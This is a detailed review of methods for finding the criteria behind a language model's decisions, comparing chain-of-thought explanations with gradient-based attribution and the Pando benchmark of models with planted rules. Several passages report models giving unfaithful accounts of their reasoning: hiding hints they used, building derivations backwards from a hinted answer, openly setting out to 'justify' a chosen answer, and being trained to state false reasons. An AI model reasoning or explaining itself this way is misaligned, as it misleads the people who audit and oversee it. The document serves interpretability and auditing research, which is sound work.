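The answer was hardest to predict in advance on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Across the five models, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on that task and was nearly always above 0.9 on the others.

A prediction doesn't show that the model had committed to an answer. So Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's internal values along the "yes" or "no" direction while it was writing. This often reversed the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. Some of the resulting reasoning contained invented facts. One model pushed towards "yes" on a sports question wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

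These results show that the direction affects the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model had already decided, because the researchers kept applying the direction throughout the reasoning and the answer. Their removal test gives some support for an early decision. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. So a model that can answer without its reasoning can still follow the reasoning when it is present.

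The criteria in the text can also be correct when the model decides early. The safety-policy model could check all three fields in one forward pass and then describe them correctly. Mayne and colleagues ask whether an explanation is accurate, regardless of whether the model used it to reach the answer.

### Steps that look important

Even when the reasoning matters as a whole, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought changed the probability of the model's final answer. They stopped the model before and after each step, let it finish 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached the same answer as in the original run. The difference between the two shares is the step's *advantage*:

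advantage = P(same answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step).

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but this changed nothing. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks look alike, but only the later one uncovered a sign error.

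Du and colleagues used other language models as judges to pick out the steps that mattered. Larger judges did better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a judge for the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

A step can have a low advantage even if the model needs it. In the loan example, the model might be unable to decide without the debt ratio but compute it in every run. Writing it down would then hardly change the probability of the final answer, because the model was always going to write it. For the same reason, a high probability at the start of the reasoning may only show that the model reliably reasons its way to that answer. The measure is useful for finding turning points, but it may miss a decision criterion that the model applies every time.

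### METR's reply

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that the hint test measures the wrong thing. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is (A)" in a single forward pass, without writing it down. If the model can use a hint only by working through it in the scratchpad, that work should be visible there.

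METR tested this with 131 hints of varying difficulty, which it called clues. One harder clue, hidden in a note about a software change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR estimated the probability that the model would work out the answer without writing anything, and classed the clue as requiring reasoning if that probability was 1% or less. To make lucky guesses unlikely, it used mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed in ten out of ten attempts.

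Among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its work nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors. Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families, which silently followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate but complex hints at close to the baseline rate. The chain of thought can also state openly what the model is doing. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer to a biology question should be A, then wrote "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

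METR's standard is looser than the one in the hint test. A model passes if it shows every major step, even if it gives a false account of where those steps came from. In METR's illustration, a model claims to have dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. It passes because its calculation matches the clue "7 + 8 * 2". A reader looking for the model's criteria would learn the calculation but be misled about its source. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

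METR also tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue without seeing the clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on trivial clues that the models often failed to mention. However, the runs with clues involved harder problems, which may have made them easier to tell apart, and METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues.

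METR's findings help explain a result that seems to contradict them. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of mentioning hints was 44% lower on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower. One might expect the opposite if models use their reasoning more on harder questions. But the hints were equally easy on both benchmarks, so the models may have been able to copy them without writing out any reasoning, even where they needed to write to solve the question.

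### The counter-reply

Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be part of the computation on hard tasks and can help people monitor models. But they object to assuming this in any particular case. A model may use the text to reach its answer on one prompt, then write text that plays no part in its answer on another, so they want researchers to test faithfulness task by task.

They also question whether a model that needs the tokens needs their content. Some models solve more problems when they can produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering, and models trained on corrupted reasoning can do about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. A model could therefore need a long chain of thought for the extra computation while the words describe something else. This is a problem mainly for anyone who infers that the text must be accurate because the model gets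 fewer answers right without it. METR's experiment is less affected, because METR checked that the text contained the steps needed to work out the clue.

Barez and colleagues also argue that a chain of thought presents a single sequence of steps, although a model processes many things in parallel. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal computation found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

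Mayne and colleagues warn that as models improve, they will be able to do more in a single forward pass, so fewer tasks will require written reasoning. METR agrees that this may happen eventually. The chain of thought would then reliably reveal fewer decisions, and any test of which decisions it reliably reveals would need repeating for each new model.

### Omission and invention

The hint test gives the same score to a chain of thought that leaves something out and one that makes something up. The difference matters when looking for decision criteria, because an incomplete chain of thought can still include fields the model used, while an invented reason leads the reader to the wrong ones.

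Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. When a model takes a shortcut and omits it from otherwise relevant reasoning, they call the text "lossy, not false", and consider it useful once somebody has validated it. When a model builds an argument around an answer it got from a hint, they call the text actively misleading. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine equalled 0.8, which gave the answer 4. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find 0.8.

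Omission may be the more common failure, because statements in a chain of thought usually help the model reach an answer. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out a hint because mentioning it would not help them do this. It also argues that such texts are often not pure rationalisations. A hint can bias the reasoning as the model writes, for example by making one argument seem more worth pursuing than another. The model would then actually use the arguments in the text, but the text would not explain why it chose them.

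Redwood Research's comparison of correct and wrong hints fits this account. All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge relying on a hint when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to about 21 points when the judge counted any mention of the hint, and to 19 when Redwood Research excluded questions that the model sometimes got right without help. A model with a correct hint can find a sound argument for the answer and leave the hint out. No sound argument supports a wrong answer, so a model that follows a wrong hint has to cite the hint, make a mistake or make something up.

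### Simple decisions

Most of the decisions that researchers use to study criteria are simple. Zhong and colleagues' models apply a planted rule and answer yes or no without writing any reasoning, so they can apply each rule in a single forward pass. A similar model that wrote a paragraph of reasoning first would not need it to apply the rule, so METR's argument would give a reader no reason to trust the paragraph. METR concedes that some behaviour may not show up in the text, such as answering questions sycophantically or taking protected characteristics such as race into account when reviewing a CV.

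The chain of thought is therefore least reliable for decisions that depend on one or two easily read fields, which include many of the decisions people most want to audit. It is more reliable when the criterion itself takes work to apply, as with the debt ratio, but only for the part that takes work. A loan model might write out the ratio in full and also be influenced by the applicant's name, which it can take into account without writing anything down.

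An evaluator can get a rough idea of which situation applies by running the same cases with the reasoning switched off. If the decisions hardly change, the model didn't need the text to make them, and the evaluator needs to check the criteria in it another way, such as by changing one field at a time. If the decisions change a lot, the text probably played a part. METR also suggests making a behaviour harder, so that the model has to use its scratchpad. For the loan model, that could mean supplying raw bank statements instead of a ready-made ratio, although the model may apply different criteria to statements than to a list of fields.

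## The case for gradient-based attribution

Models can make many simple decisions in a single forward pass, without writing any reasoning. Gradient-based attribution measures that pass directly. Its defenders argue that a field can affect the answer only through the model's arithmetic, and that anyone with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can measure the effect. Even if developers trained the safety-policy model to cite the user's authorisation as its reason, it would still have to compute its answer from oversight, logging and risk. An evaluator can measure how strongly the answer responds to each field without trusting anything the model writes.

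Gradient-based attribution also takes little compute. A single backward pass through the model scores every token of the input, while changing ten fields one at a time takes at least ten extra runs.

### From logits to field scores

The usual starting point is the difference between two logits at the point where the model answers:

Δ = logit("yes") − logit("no").

The model is more likely to answer yes than no when Δ is positive. Taking the difference cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, which would not change the decision.

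Before a model can process a token *t*, it converts the token into an embedding *e*ₜ, a long list of numbers. The gradient ∂Δ/∂*e*ₜ gives, for each number in the list, how fast Δ would change if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, computes these gradients by working backwards from Δ with the chain rule, one layer at a time. Zhong and colleagues reduce each token's gradient to its length and add up the lengths for each field:

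score(field) = Σ ‖∂Δ/∂*e*ₜ‖, summed over the tokens *t* in the field.

If embeddings had only two numbers and a token's gradient were (3, −4), the gradient's length would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the phrase "Logging is Off" had three tokens with gradient lengths 1, 1 and 5, the logging field would score their sum, 7. The researchers average each field's score over ten cases and include the averages in the evidence GPT-5.1 uses to write the rule.

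The score is a length and has no sign, so it measures how strongly a field moves the answer but not in which direction. A field with a long description may also score higher just because it has more tokens.

### When the slope is flat

A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose oversight is low and logging is off, so that the safety-policy model's answer depends on the risk score *x* alone, and suppose that

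Δ(*x*) = 10 tanh((*x* − 70) / 5).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so this is a softened version of the rule "above 70". Its slope is 2[1 − tanh²((*x* − 70) / 5)].

| Risk | Δ | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −9.99 | 0.003 |
| 72 | 3.80 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 9.99 | 0.003 |

The model answers yes when risk is 72 and when it is 90, in both cases only because risk is above 70. But the gradient is more than 600 times larger at 72. At 90, the value in the original example, the gradient is so small that risk looks irrelevant.

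Averaging over ten cases doesn't reliably solve the problem. Risk matters in only a quarter of cases under this rule, and only a tenth of risk scores lie within five points of the threshold. If the fields vary independently, the chance that at least one of ten random cases meets both conditions is about 22%.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive some of the credit. Plain gradients can give it none, which they consider a basic defect.

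### Adding up the slopes

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of whatever is being explained. It measures the slope all the way from the baseline to the actual case. If *F* is the model's output, *x* the case and *x*′ the baseline, the attribution to input *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. With only one input, the formula adds up the slope along this line, which gives the change in output. As risk rises from 50 to 90, the output changes by 9.99 − (−9.99), or about 20. The method therefore attributes the whole change to risk, even though the slope is almost zero at both ends.

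With several inputs, the attributions still add up to the whole change, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer samples the slope at separate points. In the toy example, ten evenly spaced points from 54 to 90 give 19.99, but two points, at 70 and 90, give about 40, twice the right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 points.

They also argued that, among methods that add up slopes along a path, theirs is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but they give other sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. Anyone looking for decision criteria still has to decide whether the axioms describe such criteria.

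### Relevance patching

Another approach changes how the backward pass treats the steps that make gradients unreliable. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the parts of the network, one layer at a time. Each part divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron computes 2*a* + *b*, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, then *a* contributes 6 and *b* contributes 4, so the neuron passes 60% of its relevance to *a* and 40% to *b*. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

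For a simple sum, multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same result. But language models also contain steps where this product breaks conservation. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which applies special rules to those steps.

| Step in the model | Problem with ordinary gradients | Rule in RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a list of values by their overall size | Doubling every value changes nothing, so the contributions cancel out | Treat the divisor as a constant |
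| Activation function, which multiplies a value by a factor that depends on it | The output is not proportional to the input | Treat the factor as a constant |
| Attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from several tokens | The weights also depend on the tokens | Treat the weights as constants |
| Gate, which multiplies two values | Both values get credit for the whole product | Halve the credit |

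The gate is the easiest to check. If it multiplies 2 by 3, the gradient for the 2 is 3 and the gradient for the 3 is 2. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives credits of 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the product. Halving each credit brings the total back to 6.

Treating the toy threshold like an activation function shows how these rules can help with flat slopes. If we write Δ as (*x* − 70) times a factor and hold the factor constant, the slope is Δ / (*x* − 70), which is 1.90 at a risk of 72 and 0.50 at 90. Risk still scores lower at 90, but by a factor of about 4 instead of more than 600.

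Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching, which copies the value of one part of a model from one run into another and records how the output changes. This measures the effect directly, but takes a separate run for every part. Their formula estimates it as

effect ≈ (value in the other run − value in this run) × ρ,

where ρ comes from the modified backward pass. An older method, attribution patching, uses the ordinary gradient instead of ρ. The researchers tested both on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives another an object and the model has to name the recipient. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the ordinary gradient's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, and RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention.

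Integrated gradients and RelP often identify the same neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), the two methods had 44 of their top 50 neurons in common in a model with a billion parameters. But RelP needs only one backward pass. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ten passes for integrated gradients, and RelP still did better in almost every setting they tried. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb form.

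These experiments scored parts inside the models. When Zhong and colleagues scored fields in the input instead, RelP gave modest gains, the largest of any internal method they tested.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. This is a drawback if a criterion is whatever changes the decision, because two such networks then have the same criteria. Plain and integrated gradients avoid this problem. RelP's rules also depend on the model's architecture, so someone has to choose suitable rules for each new architecture.

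### Other internal readouts

Gradients measure how the answer depends on the input. Several other methods try to work out what a model's internal values represent.

The logit lens converts the values at an intermediate layer into logits by applying the model's final step to them. This shows which words would be most likely if the model stopped there. "Risk" might rank highly halfway through, but perhaps only because the case mentions risk.

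A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at texts that activate it, and they might hope to find one that represents low oversight. The rewriting is never exact, so some of the computation remains unexplained, and a single concept can split into several features. In tests on verb forms, Arora and colleagues found that sets of ordinary neurons could be as small and accurate as sets of these features.

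Circuit tracing combines features with attribution. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that used 30 million features instead of the original neurons. They then traced which features activated or suppressed others as the model produced an answer.

One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, Claude chose visual disturbances. The trace ran through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. Pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude asked about decreased appetite instead, which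 fits a different diagnosis.

This comes close to a ranked list of criteria, and the suppression test supports the trace. But a trace describes the replacement model, an approximation of Claude, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis to test on Claude itself. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

Finding a concept inside a model also doesn't prove that the concept affected the answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and extend it to sparse features. None of the three kinds of readout reliably helped Zhong and colleagues recover planted rules.

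### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The earlier example of Claude misdescribing how it adds two numbers came from circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60, which gave a number near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

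The researchers traced the sum again in the longer conversation where Claude described carrying the 1, and found the same two paths.

A further experiment confirmed that the features affect what Claude writes. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude filled in the year of a journal citation, apparently by adding the volume number, 36, to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

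They attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add through a separate process that never required the method in those explanations.

Carrying the one gives the right answer to every sum, so testing whether the explanation predicts Claude's answers would not have revealed the mismatch. Only examining the model's internals could distinguish the two methods. Claude's explanation named the right inputs, the digits of both numbers, but described the wrong method. This differs from citing authorisation when the decision depends on oversight, which names the wrong input.

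### What a score leaves out

Attribution scores can identify a field without revealing its threshold. If the threshold in the toy example were 60 or 80 instead of 70, integrated gradients from 50 to 90 would give 19.6 instead of 20.0. The steepest point along the path may not reveal the threshold either, because a path between the embeddings of "50" and "90" passes through mixtures that correspond to no number, and the model may not treat any of them as 70. Rerunning the model with different risk scores is a simpler and more reliable way to find the threshold.

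Scores also don't show how fields combine. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, much like a rule with two conditions that must both hold. From a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path, even though the output would fall back to 0 if the other input did. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, averages over the orders in which the inputs could change and gives each of them half. The researchers concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

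The choice of baseline can matter as much as the model. Raising the baseline risk from 50 to 80 reduces the attribution to a risk of 90 from 20 to 0.35, because the model already answers yes at 80. For images, researchers often use a black image as the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding, but an ordinary language model isn't trained to treat that as missing information.

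Madsen and colleagues at the interpretability company Guide Labs trained a model, Steerling-8B, that has a natural baseline. It learned by filling in masked tokens, so it has a symbol that means "no information here". It scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training a model this way doesn't help an evaluator who has to examine one that somebody else has already trained.

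How well attributions match a model's behaviour also varies with the model and the language. In *ICE* (2026), gradients had a faithfulness score of 73.4% for the LFM2 model in French, while attention weights scored 59.6%. For Qwen in German, attention weights scored slightly higher than gradients, at 82.7% to 80.4%. Some prompts made the attributions misleading.

All of these methods need the model's weights. Companies that keep their weights private do not offer users gradients, so outsiders cannot apply the methods to Claude or GPT models. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model.

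Even with the weights, an internal signal is worth only what it adds to the other evidence. Zhong and colleagues prove that it can improve the best possible accuracy on new cases by at most

√(*I* / 2),

where *I* is the mutual information between the signal and the model's answer to a new case, once the evaluator knows that case, the earlier answers and the model's explanation. If *I* is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its whole rule truthfully and the evaluator knows this, *I* is zero.

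### Proofs that attribution can fail

An evaluator might use an attribution to predict what would happen if a field changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions may be no better than guessing for any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each field, each field's attribution depends only on its own function.

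The attribution depends on the whole path from the baseline to the case, so it may reveal nothing about how the model behaves near the case. The toy threshold, for example, has a flat output at a risk of 90, and its attribution from a baseline of 50 is 20. A model whose output rises steadily from −10 at 50 to 10 at 90 also has an attribution of 20, but a small drop in risk would lower its output. A model that outputs 10 for every risk score behaves almost exactly like the threshold near 90, yet its attribution is 0.

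The theorem states this as a limit on any test that uses only the attributions:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model's output responds to a field. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. A test with 90% sensitivity must therefore raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time on some model, which is no better than guessing "yes" at random 90% of the time.

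Attribution might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so the researchers also trained networks (none of them language models) on eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output responded to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method worked well on images.

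The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they depend only on the model's behaviour at the case itself. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients reliably detect whether the output responds to a small enough change. When risk is 90, a small change does not reach the threshold at 70, so gradients miss it. An evaluator must choose between a score that describes small changes near the case and one that describes the whole route from a baseline, and neither answers every question about a criterion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then running the model many times on altered inputs, which is close to what people who infer criteria from choices already do.

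*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" has a different meaning: the ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose unauthorised requests nearly always arrive when oversight is low. One training run might produce a model that relies on authorisation, and another an equally accurate model that relies on oversight. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which features matter in general. It is less serious for an evaluator examining one finished model, because the ranking doesn't have to hold for any other model.

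### Learning the scores

Several methods from 2026 learn attributions by training instead of calculating them from a fixed formula. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each part of a model a score, initially zero, and repeat four steps:

1. Choose at random how many parts to keep.
2. Keep roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, and replace the rest with their values from a contrasting input.
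3. Check how well the model still gives its original answer.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the result.

The number of parts changes at every training step, so training produces a single ranking that works for large and small sets. After one step of the simplest kind of training, the scores are on average equivalent to a version of integrated gradients, and further training can correct them.

The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't apply, partly because only the order of the scores matters, not their total. More importantly, the method trains directly on the question the researcher cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

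On a public benchmark for finding the parts of a model that matter, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A set of parts that exactly matched the full model would score about 1, so both scores mean that the selected parts favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. On the researchers' own measure, which gives higher scores to small sets that preserve the answer, integrated gradients sometimes scored slightly higher. The method also learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so it cannot yet explain why the model answered yes in a particular case.

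Other methods do score individual inputs. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a system to score tokens from a model's attention patterns. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) hides different groups of tokens from models that process both images and text, records how the answers change and estimates Shapley values from the results. A second network then learns to predict those values for new inputs, which avoids repeating all the runs. This network's scores are predictions of estimates, so an evaluator who relies on them has to trust the network as well.

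## Which method recovers a known rule, and how complex a rule it can be

Researchers have mostly tested these methods one at a time, on different models and tasks, so the results are hard to compare. Zhong and colleagues built *Pando* to compare them directly. They planted decision rules in 720 models, ran every method on the same ten cases from each model, and measured how well an evaluator could then predict the model's other decisions.

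With ten cases, the best methods recovered one-field rules almost perfectly and two-field rules fairly well, but did little better than guessing on four-field rules. Prefilling "because" worked better than any internal method on models that had learned to explain themselves truthfully, while RelP, the modified gradient method, worked best on models that had learned to give false explanations or none.

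### When a tool finds what asking would reveal

A tool that reads a model's internal values can look more useful than it is. Suppose researchers train a model to approve only used cars, and the tool finds the word "used". The model might have given the same answer to a plain question, so the result doesn't show that the tool was needed. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder.

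There is some evidence that the choice of method matters. *AuditBench* gave an AI agent 13 different sets of tools for investigating 56 models, each fine-tuned to show one of 14 behaviours. Tools that only prompted the model worked best overall, and tools that examined its internals helped mainly on the easier targets. But Zhong and colleagues object that the comparison was uneven, because the agent could prompt the models extensively, while its sparse autoencoder results covered a fixed set of 50 prompts.

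*Pando* avoids both problems. Every method gets the same cases, and the researchers control whether the models' explanations are true.

### The models and the test

Each model makes one of three decisions: whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. Each case has ten fields, five numeric and five with two possible values. For each model, the researchers generated a random decision tree of depth one to four. They fine-tuned a copy of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on answers with true reasons, answers with false reasons or answers alone. The false reasons came from a second tree that shared no fields with the first.

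They trained 20 models for each combination of decision, depth and kind of example, for a total of 720. The training examples used about 1,000 different sentence patterns. The test cases used a wording that did not appear in the training examples, so a model could not succeed by memorising a format.

Each model then answered 100 test cases, half of them with the answer yes. GPT-5.1 received ten of these cases with the model's answers, plus one method's output on them, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to the other 90 cases, which gave the held-out accuracy. As a baseline, GPT-5.1 also wrote a rule from only the ten cases and the model's answers. The instructions to GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 stayed the same throughout, so differences in accuracy should come from the methods' output or from chance.

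Random guessing would score 50%. Always predicting the more common answer among the ten cases scored slightly less, about 48%, because each extra yes among the ten leaves one fewer among the other 90.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Written out in full, the √(*I* / 2) limit from the previous section is

0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

*D* is the ten cases with their answers, *V* is the model's explanation, and *W* is the tool's output. *X* is a new case, and *Y* is the model's answer to it. *A* is the accuracy of the best possible evaluator that has the listed information.

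An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the ten cases and the explanation make a yes 60% likely for a new case. The best guess is yes, which is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the tool's output raises this probability to 90% half the time and lowers it to 30% the other half. The best guess is then yes in the first half, which is right 90% of the time, and no in the second, which is right 70% of the time. The average is 80%, a gain of 20 points.

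The gain is at most the average shift in the probability, which is 30 points here. By Pinsker's inequality, each shift is at most √(*KL* / 2), where *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The average *KL* is the mutual information *I*. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the gain is at most √(*I* / 2). In this example, *I* is about 0.205, so this bound is about 32 points.

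The limit applies only to the best possible evaluator, which GPT-5.1 is not. GPT-5.1 may miss a pattern in the ten cases, and a tool could improve its predictions by pointing out that pattern, even if *I* were zero. So an improvement does not necessarily mean that the tool supplied information the cases lacked.

### Truthful, false and missing explanations

The table shows the held-out accuracy for each method, averaged over all depths.

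| Output added to the ten cases | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled "because" | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

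Each figure is an average over about 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly two points either way. The columns cover different models, so comparing methods within a column is safer. These comparisons are also more precise than the intervals would imply, because every method was given the same cases from the same models, and much of the spread comes from mixing easy and hard rules.

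Adding truthful explanations to the ten cases raised accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 6.4 points for RelP. Even with the truthful explanations, GPT-5.1 predicted fewer than 82% of decisions correctly. Each explanation describes only one path through the tree, and the ten-token limit cuts many of them short. A truthful model could probably convey more of its rule in a longer answer.

False explanations lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and reduced field F1, which scores the list of fields, from 64.2% to 56.2%. Fields from the false explanation appeared in GPT-5.1's rules 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected if it had picked wrong fields at random. RelP showed no such bias. Accuracy probably fell only slightly because GPT-5.1 also saw the model's answers and could discount an explanation that did not fit them.

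Prefilling beats RelP by 2.4 points if the explanations are true and trails it by 5.6 points if they are false. If those are the only two possibilities, then as a rough guide, an evaluator should prefer prefilling only when the explanations are at least 70% likely to be true.

Prefilling added 1.4 points even for models that had learned to give only answers. Their continuations were often empty, but Zhong and colleagues note that these models sometimes gave relevant information when asked for a reason.

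The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing never improved accuracy by more than half a point. Circuit tracing reduced it by about two points when explanations were truthful or missing. Its output was so long that the researchers had to filter and cut it to about 200,000 tokens, which may have made the useful parts hard to find.

### How accuracy falls with depth

Averages over all depths hide a steep decline. The next table covers the models with no explanation training, with field F1 as a percentage.

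| Depth | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, ten cases alone | Field F1, RelP | Field F1, ten cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 98.6% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 34.0% |

At depth one, the remaining errors are about what one would expect from imprecise thresholds. If a numeric field with evenly spread values decides the answer, the natural guess for the threshold is halfway between the closest yes and the closest no. With ten cases, this guess is off by about 5% of the field's range on average, so the rule is right about 95% of the time. Half the fields have only two values and need no precise threshold, which raises the expected average accuracy to about 97.5%.

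Deeper trees are harder partly because ten cases cannot cover them. A tree of depth four has 16 endpoints, or leaves, each with its own answer. If every leaf is equally likely, ten random cases have about a 52% chance, or (15/16)¹⁰, of missing any particular leaf, and on average they reach only 7.6 of the 16.

An evaluator who knew every field and threshold in the tree would therefore still have to guess on about half of new cases, and would score about 74%. The same calculation gives 87% at depth three and 97% at depth two. RelP's scores at depths three and four are well below these levels, so unseen leaves explain only part of the decline, and the evaluator also missed fields and thresholds.

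### Finding fields without finding thresholds

For RelP at depth four, precision was 80.8% and recall was 46.2%, so GPT-5.1's rules included about two of the four fields on average, and most of the fields they included were right. With the ten cases alone, precision was 50.1% and recall 27.5%.

Field F1 does not show this difference between precision and recall. A report that listed all ten fields would be useless, but it would have 40% precision and 100% recall. Its field F1 would be 57%, which matches RelP's score at depth four.

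Knowing two of the four fields is not enough to predict the model well. An evaluator who knew the exact thresholds for two fields, and the more common answer for each combination of their values, would be right only about two-thirds of the time. This is a rough estimate that assumes answers are split evenly among the 16 leaves, with no other pattern.

Thresholds are even harder to find, especially near the bottom of a tree. All ten cases go through the top test, but only about five reach each test on the second level, 2.5 on the third and 1.25 on the fourth. One case is not enough to locate a threshold, or even to tell which side of it leads to a yes.

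This explains why RelP's advantage differs between the two measures. Its lead over the ten cases alone in field F1 grows from 6.1 points at depth one to 22.7 at depth four. Its lead in accuracy is about 6.5 points at depths two and three, but only 3.6 at depth four. At that depth, RelP still identifies fields that the ten cases alone would not reveal, but the evaluator has too few cases to work out how the model uses them.

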